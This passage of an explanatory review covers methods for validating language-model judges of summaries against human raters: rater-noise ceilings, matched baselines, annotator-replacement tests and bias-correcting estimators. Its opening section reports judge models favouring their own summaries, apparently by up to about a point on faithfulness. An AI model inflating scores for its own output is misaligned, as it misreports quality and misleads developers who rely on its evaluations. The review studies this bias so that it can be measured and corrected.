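Liu and colleagues then put the self-judgements back in, which reversed three of the average gaps between human and model summaries. The table shows those three gaps and the two that changed most without reversing. A positive gap means the human summaries scored higher on the 1-to-5 scale.

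| Model and quality | Gap without self-judgement | Gap with self-judgement | Implied self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, coherence | +0.02 | −0.13 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, conciseness | +0.09 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coherence | +0.06 | −0.02 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, faithfulness | +0.49 | +0.26 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3.5, faithfulness | +0.53 | +0.33 | 1.00 |

The last column is not in the study but follows from its figures. Adding a fifth judge to four others moves the average by only a fifth of the difference between that judge and the rest. For GPT-5.4's coherence, the gap moved by 0.15, so the model must have favoured its own summaries by about

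$$5 \times 0.15 = 0.75$$

points more than the other judges did. Some of this could be general generosity rather than self-preference.

Scores shifted most on faithfulness, where Claude seems to have given itself more than one extra point. A developer who used the same model to write summaries and check their accuracy could therefore get a badly misleading result. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-preference is most visible on coherence and conciseness, where the reversals occurred, but they occurred there because the gaps were already small.

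In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict the main finding. They tested nine small models as judges, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on summaries of news stories and how-to articles. Each judge compared a human summary with a model summary, both about 100 words long, and saw the pair in both orders. Each of the nine rarely chose the human summary. Most chose the model summary more often when it shared fewer words with the human one. When the two were very similar, the choice usually depended on their order.

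The difference could be due to the judges, since Liu and colleagues used far larger ones, or to the human summaries. Fang and colleagues took their news stories from CNN/DailyMail, and SummEval's experts had rated that dataset's reference summaries low for coherence, so a judge that prefers the model's summary may often be right. Fang and colleagues didn't ask people which summaries were better, so their results can't separate a bias towards machine-written text from a reasonable preference.

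### Who is speaking

A summary of an interview or a meeting can credit a remark to the wrong person. To catch this, a judge has to follow who is speaking. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using short exchanges from novels, Chinese screenplays and videos of experts explaining a subject to people at different levels. Given a remark by a known speaker and the reply to it, the model had to pick who replied from four or five candidates.

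In one exchange, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and insists that he isn't imagining a plot. The other speaker replies that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Ron is the obvious guess for that speaker, since Harry was just thinking about him. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of 0.75 and Ron 0.10, because the reply sounded cautious and logical. It matched the tone of the reply to a character description and missed the clue in Harry's thoughts.

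The best model, an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while 20 volunteers were right 90.8% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers had removed every exchange on which another model, Qwen-max, was more than 50% confident in the right answer, which cut the set from over 110,000 exchanges to 28,565. This made the test harder for models than ordinary dialogue would be. The volunteers saw a different selection of exchanges, which the model DeepSeek-R1 had got confidently wrong. People found many of these easy, but the gap on typical dialogue is probably smaller than 22 points.

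The models date from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had the right speaker among their top two choices nearly every time. Models trained to reason did better than others. Extra training on role-playing lowered accuracy, so being good at playing a character doesn't seem to make a model better at recognising one.

### Checking one claim at a time

Many of these errors arise because the judge forms an overall impression of the summary. The main alternative is to check the summary piece by piece. *FineSurE* (2024) assesses faithfulness to the source, completeness (whether the summary includes all the source's key facts) and conciseness (whether it includes little else).

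*FineSurE* also sorts factual errors into seven types: information that doesn't come from the source, a wrong action or relation, a wrong person or thing, a wrong circumstance such as a time or place, a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, a false link between statements, and grammar that spoils the meaning. A quotation credited to the wrong speaker would count as a wrong person, so the judge would have to name the error instead of just lowering the score.

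Suppose an article about a new tram line has five key facts, and a summary of it has four sentences. Three of the sentences are accurate, so faithfulness is 3/4. Three contain a key fact, so conciseness is also 3/4. But two of those three repeat the same fact, so the summary covers only two of the five, and completeness is 2/5. An editor can see from these scores that the summary's biggest fault is what it leaves out, which an overall rating of 3 out of 5 would not show.

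Other methods split sentences into single claims and look for evidence outside the source. SAFE, one of four that Liu and colleagues used, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, discards irrelevant ones, and runs up to five rounds of web searches on each of the rest. VeriScore skips opinions and metaphors because no search could confirm them. All four methods scored the human summaries higher on average than the models', by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. But all four used GPT-5.4 to check the claims, so the same errors could affect all their scores.

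The result also depends on what counts as evidence. When Liu and colleagues allowed only the source document, human summaries of science papers scored 0.689, below the models' average of 0.741. When they also allowed web pages, the human score recovered. The human writers had used true background facts from outside the papers to explain the research to general readers, and the source-only check counted these facts as unsupported.

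CodeRPE's judge made the opposite mistake when it accepted the claim about the newline without evidence. Checking the summary against the code alone would have caught this mistake, but it would also reject a helpful explanation of a technical term. The developer has to decide whether the summary may add background and, if so, give the checker sources to confirm it.

Even with the right evidence, claim-by-claim checking can miss a misleading summary. If every statement in the longer summary of the Heard interview were accurate, it could pass every check and still leave readers with the wrong idea of who won the trial. Checking the summary against a list of key facts would catch this only if the list included the overall verdict. Someone has to choose those facts, and a reader interested in the law would choose different ones from a reader interested in gossip. The models that Cachola and colleagues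 tested could not reliably make that choice for real readers.

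## Checking a judge against people before relying on it

A judge that agrees with SummEval's experts may still disagree with a particular newsroom's readers. The developer has to test it on the newsroom's own summaries and compare its judgments with those of the readers.

1. Settle the prompts and roles first, using summaries that won't be in the test.
2. Draw a random sample of the summaries the judge will have to rate. Keeping only the best and worst, as Wu and colleagues did, makes a judge look better than it is.
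3. Have several people rate every summary without seeing one another's ratings, and store each person's ratings separately.
4. Run the judge with and without roles, using the same model, the same criteria and the same number of calls.
5. Compare both judges with the people, and calculate an interval for the difference between the two judges.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. That is enough to estimate roughly how well a judge agrees with people. With 100 summaries, a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.69. Showing whether roles helped usually takes more summaries. If the plain judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.57, the role-playing judge's at 0.62, and the two judges' scores with each other at 0.8, it would take about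 400 summaries, by a standard approximation, for the confidence interval of the difference to exclude zero.

Developers can find some of a judge's faults without human ratings. Dev and colleagues rewrote answers so that they clearly deserved a different verdict but kept the same topic and structure, then checked whether the judge's verdict changed. A developer could take an accurate summary of the Heard interview, change it to name the wrong winner of the trial, and see whether the consistency score drops.

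### The ceiling set by rater noise

Even a perfect judge would not correlate perfectly with a panel's average rating, because another panel of the same kind would have given a slightly different average. Narayanan estimated the reliability of a single SummEval expert, meaning the correlation between one expert's ratings and another's, at 0.559 for coherence. The Spearman–Brown formula turns this into the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

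$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}, \qquad R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.559}{1 + 2 \times 0.559} = 0.792$$

This is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of three. Both averages contain noise. A perfect judge's scores would contain none, so they would correlate more strongly with the panel, at the square root of its reliability:

$$\sqrt{0.792} = 0.890$$

No judge can be expected to exceed this ceiling on coherence except by luck. The table compares the ceilings with the results of Narayanan's largest judge. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

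| Quality | Ceiling | One expert and the other two | Judge and all three experts | Judge as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.890 | 0.722 | 0.568 | 64% |
| Consistency | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.605 | 62% |
| Fluency | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.433 | 46% |
| Relevance | 0.845 | 0.595 | 0.594 | 70% |

The judge's correlation is highest on consistency but closest to the ceiling on relevance, where the experts agreed least. More raters would raise the ceiling, though each added rater would raise it by less. On coherence, the ceiling would be 0.93 with five experts and 0.96 with ten.

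These ceilings may be too high. The formula counts everything the raters have in common as real information about the summary, but SummEval's experts saw one another's scores before their second round. Narayanan points out a similar problem with HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of rated chatbot answers that publish only the three most similar of up to five ratings.

A high ceiling also doesn't show that the panel measured the right thing. The average coherence rating from SummEval's five crowdworkers had a reliability of 0.829 and so a ceiling of 0.911, higher than the experts'. Yet the judge's correlation with that average was only 0.03, and it is still 0.03 after dividing by the ceiling. Reliability shows only that similar raters would probably give similar ratings again. Five people who all rated how interesting the article was, instead of the summary's coherence, could be very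 reliable. Narayanan's test of whether ratings differ from one system to another can expose such a panel, but a panel that passes may still not have rated coherence.

### One person against the rest of the panel

A single human rater can't reach the ceiling either, so a fairer target is the matched human baseline, which is how well one person agrees with the pooled ratings of the others. For SummEval, this baseline is in the column for one expert and the other two. By this standard, the judge did as well as one expert on relevance and much worse on consistency. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because it is compared with the average of three experts, which is less noisy than the average of two used for the single expert.

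Many studies compare the judge's ratings with a pooled human label but compare people's ratings with one another's. This gives the judge an easier target, because pooling removes some of the noise in individual ratings.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tested how much this matters on three software tasks. Three people had rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six had rated each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes explaining a change), and nine had rated the readability of each of 124 pieces of code. The researchers held out each rater in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others'. They then compared the judge with the median of the whole panel. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for five of the nine comparisons. The newer models are Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and the multi-agent methods are CodeVisionary and SE-Jury.

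| Task | People with one another | One person with the rest | Best judge in the original study | Three newer models | Two multi-agent methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.49 to 0.59 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.53, 0.57 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.45 to 0.54 | 0.52, 0.15 |
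| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.64 | 0.37, −0.04 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 0.52, 0.46 |

The best judges from the original studies fell behind the matched baseline in all nine comparisons, though the gap for readability could be due to chance. In the last two rows, they seem to beat people if compared with the first column of figures instead.

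The newer judges didn't close the gap consistently. None of the five beat the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons. The multi-agent methods were statistically level with the human baseline on readability, but SE-Jury did worse than chance on why a change was made.

The newer models may be capable of more than this, because the researchers reused the original prompts word for word, and those suited older models. To save money, they also ran both multi-agent methods on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Alpha penalises a judge that uses the scale differently from people, even if it ranks the items well. None of the tasks involved news, so the gaps may be a different size for news summaries, but the problem with the usual comparison still applies.

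### Why judges seem to win on disputed items

Language-model judges often look best on the summaries that people disagree about most. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that even random labels can produce this effect. Suppose two people label a summary "good" or "bad" and disagree. A label chosen by coin toss must match one of them. Across many such summaries, the two people agree with each other 0% of the time, while the coin toss matches each of them about half the time.

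They found the same pattern in SummEval by sorting the summaries by how many of the three experts gave the median rating. The table shows alpha for coherence with Mistral Large 2 as the judge.

| Summaries | Experts with one another | Judge with the experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| All three experts agreed (12%) | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| All three experts differed (21%) | 0.19 | 0.55 |

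The judge appears nearly as good as an expert across all the summaries, but it is far behind on those with the clearest answers. This is partly because it almost never gave a 5, although 5 was the median expert rating for more than 24% of the summaries. It could still rank the undisputed summaries reasonably well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.62, slightly higher than on the disputed ones. A developer who looked only at the overall alpha would not know that the judge needed recalibrating at the top of the scale.

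Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. They also propose a measure for cases where people can reasonably differ. It groups summaries by their median human rating, then compares the spread of the judge's ratings in each group with the spread of people's ratings. The measure doesn't require a single correct rating, but it can miss errors where the judge swaps ratings between summaries in the same group.

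Sorting the summaries by agreement introduces a bias. If researchers select the summaries on which certain people disagreed, those people will by definition have low agreement on them. A judge that had no part in the selection doesn't have this disadvantage, and the matched baseline doesn't remove the bias.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tested a language model judge by comparing it with a person in the same role. On the code summaries whose content the raters disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than the matched baseline. The researchers then had one of the three raters act as the judge and used the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. The human judge's lead was 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo when scored against the same two raters. GPT-4-turbo's lead over the baseline is therefore not evidence that it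 judges disputed summaries better than people do.

The results for commit messages were less one-sided. On the half with the most disagreement about why a change was made, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.63, compared with 0.40 between people. But the matched baseline was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead over it could be due to chance. When the researchers compared GPT-4 with each person separately, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07.

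Selecting undisputed items has the opposite effect, because each person's agreement with the rest is then perfect by construction. When the researchers let only the other five raters decide which commit messages were undisputed, the held-out person's agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 on what had changed and to 0.76 on why. GPT-4 still did significantly worse.

The paper offers a score called human-ceiling agreement for developers who need a single number. Suppose three people all rate a summary 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. If people use all five ratings equally often, a random scorer would be 2 points away on average. A judge that gives a 4 is 1 point away, which is halfway between random scoring and human agreement, so it scores 0.5 on that item. Items on which people agree closely get more weight, and items on which they agree no better than chance get none. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on why a change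 was made, and the three newer models scored between 0.75 and 0.80. A few judges scored above 1 on readability, which means only that their ratings were closer to people's ratings than people's ratings were to one another.

### A rule for replacing a human rater

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test gives developers a yes-or-no answer about whether to use the judge, which a correlation of 0.57 doesn't provide.

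For each summary, the test leaves out one rater and checks whether that person or the judge is closer to the remaining raters. Over all summaries, let $p_J$ be the share on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and $p_H$ the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both. The judge beats that rater if the data show, at the usual level of statistical significance, that

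$$p_J > p_H - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The developer repeats this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance for experts is generous. Suppose that out of 200 summaries the judge is closer on 50, the expert is closer on 64 and they tie on 86. Then $p_J$ is 0.68 and $p_H$ is 0.75. The judge counts as the winner because 0.68 is significantly higher than 0.55, which is 0.75 minus the allowance of 0.2, even though the expert is closer more often. A developer who needs a judge as good as an expert should choose a smaller allowance before seeing the results.

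On SummEval, six models from 2024 and earlier all failed, and none beat a single expert. When the researchers added four example ratings to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on average across repeated tests, each on a sample of 100 items. The examples probably helped the models use the scale as the experts did.

The test also has a weakness on this dataset. Without samples, Mistral-7B had the lowest correlation with the experts (0.12) but the highest average $p_J$ (0.62), while GPT-4o had the highest correlation (0.54) and an average $p_J$ of only 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven spread of the ratings. Most SummEval summaries got high marks for consistency and fluency, so a model that gives nearly everything a high mark will often be close to the experts without telling good summaries from bad. The test should therefore be used together with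 a correlation.

It also requires the same people to rate every item, which crowdworkers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The judge passes if the replacement doesn't increase disagreement by more than 10%, after allowing for chance. On SummEval, the experts' alpha was 0.60, so their disagreement was 0.40 and the judge could lower alpha by at most 0.04. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in the panel, alpha rose to 0.65. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell to 0.54, outside the limit.

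Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases when they reasoned before answering. Counting each judge's best result from up to five ways of prompting raised this to 95, but picking the best of several attempts makes passing by chance more likely. One set of images came with known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

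The researchers advise against using the test when people's alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because agreement was already so low that the judge could hardly reduce it further.

In another simulation, a judge that always matched the larger of two groups of raters usually passed. If a panel has eight casual fans and two die-hard fans, a judge could therefore pass even if it couldn't predict die-hards' ratings at all. To test a role meant to represent die-hards, the developer has to use only die-hard fans' ratings, with at least three of these fans rating each summary.

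### Correcting the judge's average

A judge that fails these tests can still help estimate how good a large set of summaries is on average. Suppose a judge rates 5,000 summaries and the average is 4.2. People and the judge both rate another 200 from the same source, and on those the people's ratings are 0.3 points lower on average. The corrected estimate is

$$4.2 + (-0.3) = 3.9$$

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. It removes the judge's overall generosity or harshness, whatever the cause, provided the 200 are a random sample.

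How much precision the judge adds depends on how well it agrees with people. The standard error of the corrected average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_J^2}{5000} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{200}}$$

where $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the judge's ratings and $\sigma_D$ that of the human-minus-judge differences. Let people's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the judge's 0.8. The 200 human ratings alone would give a 95% interval of 0.12 points either side of the average. If the judge's ratings correlate with people's at 0.83, $\sigma_D$ is 0.5 and the interval shrinks to 0.07 either side. Getting that from people alone would take nearly 600 ratings.

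With a correlation of 0.57, as for Narayanan's judge on coherence, the interval is plus or minus 0.11, which is hardly an improvement. Below about 0.46, this simple correction would be less precise than ignoring the judge. It also corrects only the average, so an editor can't use it to tell which of two summaries is better.

### When the raters differ from the readers

The simple correction also fails if the raters aren't typical of the readers. Crowdworkers are often younger than a newspaper's audience, and some drop out before finishing. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed an estimator for this problem that also makes use of role-played ratings. In their method, a judge plays each rater and each intended reader, but its ratings are only one input to a model that predicts human ratings. The estimate is

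$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t} \hat\mu_i + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s} \hat\alpha_j\,(Y_j - \hat\mu_j)$$

The first part averages the predicted ratings $\hat\mu_i$ over $N_t$ cases that represent the intended readers. The second part corrects that average using the $N_s$ cases in the rating panel, where $Y_j$ is a real rating. The weight $\hat\alpha_j$ is larger for people who are rarer on the panel than among the readers, or who are more likely to drop out, and it is zero for ratings that nobody completed.

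An invented example shows how the two parts work together. A newspaper wants to know how its readers would rate its sports summaries.

| | Casual fans | Die-hard fans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the panel | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the readers | 50% | 50% |
| Real average rating | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Predicted rating | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Weight (share of readers ÷ share of panel) | 0.625 | 2.5 |

The true average for the readers is 3.0. The panel's average is 3.6, because it has too many casual fans. The average prediction is 3.75, because the predictions are too generous. The simple correction, without weights, lowers this by the panel's average error of 0.6 and gives 3.15. With the weights, the result is right:

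$$3.75 + 0.8 \times 0.625 \times (-0.5) + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times (-1.0) = 3.0$$

If the predictions were perfect, every error in the second part would be zero and wrong weights would do no harm. The method is called doubly robust because either the predictions or the weights must be good enough, but not both. The researchers split the data into groups and make the predictions for each group with a model trained on the other groups, so that the model isn't tested on ratings it learned from.

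The main assumption is that panel members and readers with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, give the same text the same rating. If crowdworkers who call themselves die-hard fans know less about football than the die-hard fans who read the newspaper, the estimate will be wrong. The weights also can't represent a kind of reader who is missing from the panel, since there are no ratings from such readers to give more weight to.

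Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues tested the method on one artificial dataset and two based on real collections of chatbot conversations, varying how unrepresentative the panel was and how well the role-played ratings matched people's. Intervals based on the role-played ratings alone or the human ratings alone didn't contain the true average about as often as they should. The new method's intervals stayed reliable at levels of panel bias where those from existing corrections did not, and its estimates were less biased. But the researchers created the panel bias themselves, so the method still needs a test on a panel with naturally occurring bias, and on summaries. It is a sensible approach for developers who want to use roles, because it doesn't require the roles to be accurate.

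### How often researchers check

In a survey of research on text generation, 37% of the papers that used a language model as a judge compared the judge with people. For the survey, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers presented at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept 3,334 on generating text. Of these, 679 used a judge and 254 compared it with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff draw on this survey when they write that fewer than 8% of studies using a judge in this field validate it against people, but that figure is the share of all 3,334 papers, including those that didn't use a judge.

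Nearly two thirds of the papers with a judge did not report comparing it with human raters, though many could have. In 179 papers, researchers used both a judge and human raters without comparing them, and in about three quarters of these, both had rated at least one of the same qualities. The exact percentages are uncertain because nine researchers who checked a sample of 90 papers agreed with the model about 89% of the time on whether a comparison was present.

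In the published comparisons, agreement between judges and people also depended on what was being scored. In 70 papers that Yang, Feldhus and colleagues read by hand, judges typically had moderately high correlations with people on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. A good result for overall quality therefore doesn't justify using a judge's separate scores for qualities such as fluency and coherence.

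### What to report

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing only the model could shift a judge's leniency by as much as 56 percentage points, so "we used an LLM judge" tells a reader very little. A report on a judge should state:

- who the human raters were, how many rated each summary, what instructions they had and whether they saw one another's ratings;
- how the researchers chose the summaries, and whether they left any out;
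- the exact version of the model, its settings and the date of the test;
- the full prompt, including the criteria, the scale and any sample ratings;
- the text of every role and how the researchers or the model wrote it;
- the number of calls and votes per summary, how they were combined, and how a plain judge did with the same number;
- the agreement with people on each quality, the typical size and direction of the errors, and the matched human baseline;
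- a 95% interval for each of these figures. If the sample includes several summaries of the same article, the calculation should resample whole articles, as Narayanan's did, because those summaries aren't independent.

The individual human ratings should be published too. Without them, nobody else can calculate the baseline or find out whether two kinds of reader disagreed.
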